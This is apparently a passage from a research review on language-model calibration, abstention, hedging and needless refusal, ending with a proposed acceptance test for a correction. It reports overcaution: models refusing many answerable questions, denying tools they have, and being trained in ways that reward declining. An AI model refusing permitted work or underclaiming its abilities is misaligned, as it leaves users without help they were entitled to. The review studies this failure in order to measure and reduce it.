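Some researchers would have models abstain even if that means losing some correct answers. Someone who asks for a drug dose and cannot check it may be safer with no number than with one that is probably right. Abstaining can also lose little when the question is faulty. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that reasoning models often identify within a few sentences that a question lacks a necessary fact, then answer anyway. Training on a single unlabelled example made this nearly ten times less common. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a small model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. Mistaken refusals rose only slightly, and accuracy on answerable questions improved.

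Those results concern questions that nobody could answer as asked, so they don't show that a model can, with little loss, decline the answerable questions it would get wrong, which is where the simulated loss arises. Abstention training also gives a developer little control over how cautious the model becomes. Zhang and colleagues retrained one method with three different rewards for declining, and in eight of nine settings the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points. A developer couldn't adjust that reward to make the model more cautious about contracts than about films.

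Yona and colleagues prefer an honestly hedged answer to abstention, which would withhold some right answers. They reply to the objection that constant hedging annoys people by saying that a hedge can apply to just one date or one line of code. There is some evidence that developers can train models to hedge honestly. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning on trivia alone, and the faithfulness of its stated confidence rose from 0.60 to 0.84 on average across ten datasets. Its accuracy also rose, from 31% to 41%.

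The trained Llama's confidence was still a poor guide to the truth. Its average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 50% confidence. Qwen3-8B did better, at 0.19. Asking a model to hedge is even less reliable. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that this brought limited and inconsistent gains. In one test it raised a small Mistral model's calibration error from 0.239 to 0.251, while the paper's own method lowered it to 0.12 or less. Hedges also depend on readers, who may ignore them or have nobody else to ask.

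The remaining camp would put the effort into improving answers and tools. Zhang and colleagues have the best evidence for this. They compared a model trained to abstain with the original model plus a separate check that withheld its least consistent answers, with both answering the same share of questions. In both cases, the original model had got about 84% of the withheld questions wrong. The trained model made fewer errors mainly because its answers were better, not because it was better at choosing when to decline. Training a model purely for accuracy and adding a separate check gave an average error rate 1.5 points lower than the strongest abstention method, though it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

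Wang's results support the same conclusion for agents. Showing models their own past calibration scores didn't significantly reduce the rate at which they went ahead with tasks in their weak subjects and failed. An outside system that decided for them whether to go ahead cut that rate from 60% to 14%. However, the measure didn't count handing a task over as a failure, so a system that handed over every task would have scored 0%.

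A more capable model still needs good confidence estimates. The separate check in Zhang and colleagues' method has to tell right answers from wrong ones, and training for accuracy often weakened the signals it could use, especially in Llama. Their experiments used small models answering factual questions without tools. Yona and colleagues argue that tools make self-knowledge more important, because an agent has to decide when to search and whether to believe what it finds.

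The right choice depends on the task more than this dispute suggests. For a missing timer, the best correction is to add one, and until then the model should decline, since it has no right answers to withhold. For the actor's age, a hedge barely inconveniences the reader. The illustrator's contract is the hard case because she can't check the model's review, and a refusal leaves her without one. A hedge on clause 7 is better than a refusal or a general warning because it gives her a question to ask, but only if the model's hedges tend to appear on the clauses it gets wrong.

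### Needless refusals and denied abilities

Underclaiming does harm even when it makes a model look careful. If a model could find the harmful terms in most contracts but says it can't review contracts, an illustrator who asks for help with one has to pay a solicitor or sign without any review. The developer may never find out, because a user who gets a refusal has no wrong answer to report.

Some models refuse many questions they could answer. In *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline when the supplied documents are inadequate, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases it should have refused but refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) nearly eliminated unsupported answers, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini refused 10% of answerable questions.

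A model can have a high refusal rate without underclaiming. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of its questions, and it treats this as excessive. But declining was sensible if the models would have got most of those questions wrong. An evaluator can check this by requiring an answer to each declined question and grading it.

Models can also refuse for reasons unrelated to ability. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to take on personas and found needless refusal rates from 0% to 87% when the models had to judge whether text was offensive. For a task about logical relations between sentences, the average rate was 1.4%. The models were presumably avoiding the offensive material, so these rates don't measure what the models implied about their abilities.

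Other evidence suggests that over-refusal isn't inevitable. Aggarwal's 12 models declined none of 864 answerable questions. But those questions were easy, such as whether a number on the panel was above 42.6, and a model might refuse harder questions it could answer. Training can also cause over-refusal. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes this as predictable, because a model earns one reward just by declining but earns the other only if it accepts a question and answers it correctly. Its remedy is to add training questions that look doubtful but have enough evidence to answer.

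There is much less evidence on how often models deny abilities they have, such as when a model with a working search tool says it can't search the web. The studies above count refusals to answer, not false statements about tools. These denials are easy to test for because the application has a list of the model's tools. For each tool, the evaluator makes requests that require it and counts the replies in which the model denies having it.

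### A short acceptance test

Before training starts, the developer should set aside the test tasks and write down which results would count as failure. It also helps to calculate what a few mindless strategies would score, such as always declining, always accepting and always adding "probably". Aggarwal set a target of 42 on one measure in advance, then found that declining everything would have scored 50.

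A good test of a correction uses about 600 possible tasks, divided equally among new examples of the kinds used in training, kinds left out of training, and longer jobs that need tools. If removing a tool or file would make a task impossible, the test also includes that version. It repeats some tasks in another format, such as speech instead of text. With 600 possible tasks, a rise in refusals from 5% to 10% would be clearly distinguishable from chance, but with 100 it would not.

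A user study should recruit people who use assistants regularly but haven't tried this one on these tasks, including some who can't check the work themselves. Each person sees a realistic mixture of replies from either the old or the new version, assigned at random. For each reply, they estimate the chance of success and decide whether to rely on it.

For both versions and each kind of task, the evaluation should record the success rate, the self-estimate, the conveyed confidence, the AUROC of both sets of estimates, the two refusal error rates, and the model's logged actions.

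The correction fails if any of the following happens, even if the average overclaim has fallen to zero. The margins are suggestions, and a medical product would need stricter ones.

- On the kinds of task left out of training, the overclaim falls by less than half as much as on the trained kinds.
- Users' estimates still barely separate successes from failures, with an AUROC below 0.7.
- The model declines at least 5 percentage points more of the possible tasks than before, or denies having a tool that works.
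- It expresses more doubt but accepts impossible tasks about as often as the old version did.
- Its success rate falls by more than 2 points, counting refusals as failures.
- Most of the improvement disappears when the format changes.
- On any kind of task, users now expect a success rate at least 10 points below the real one.
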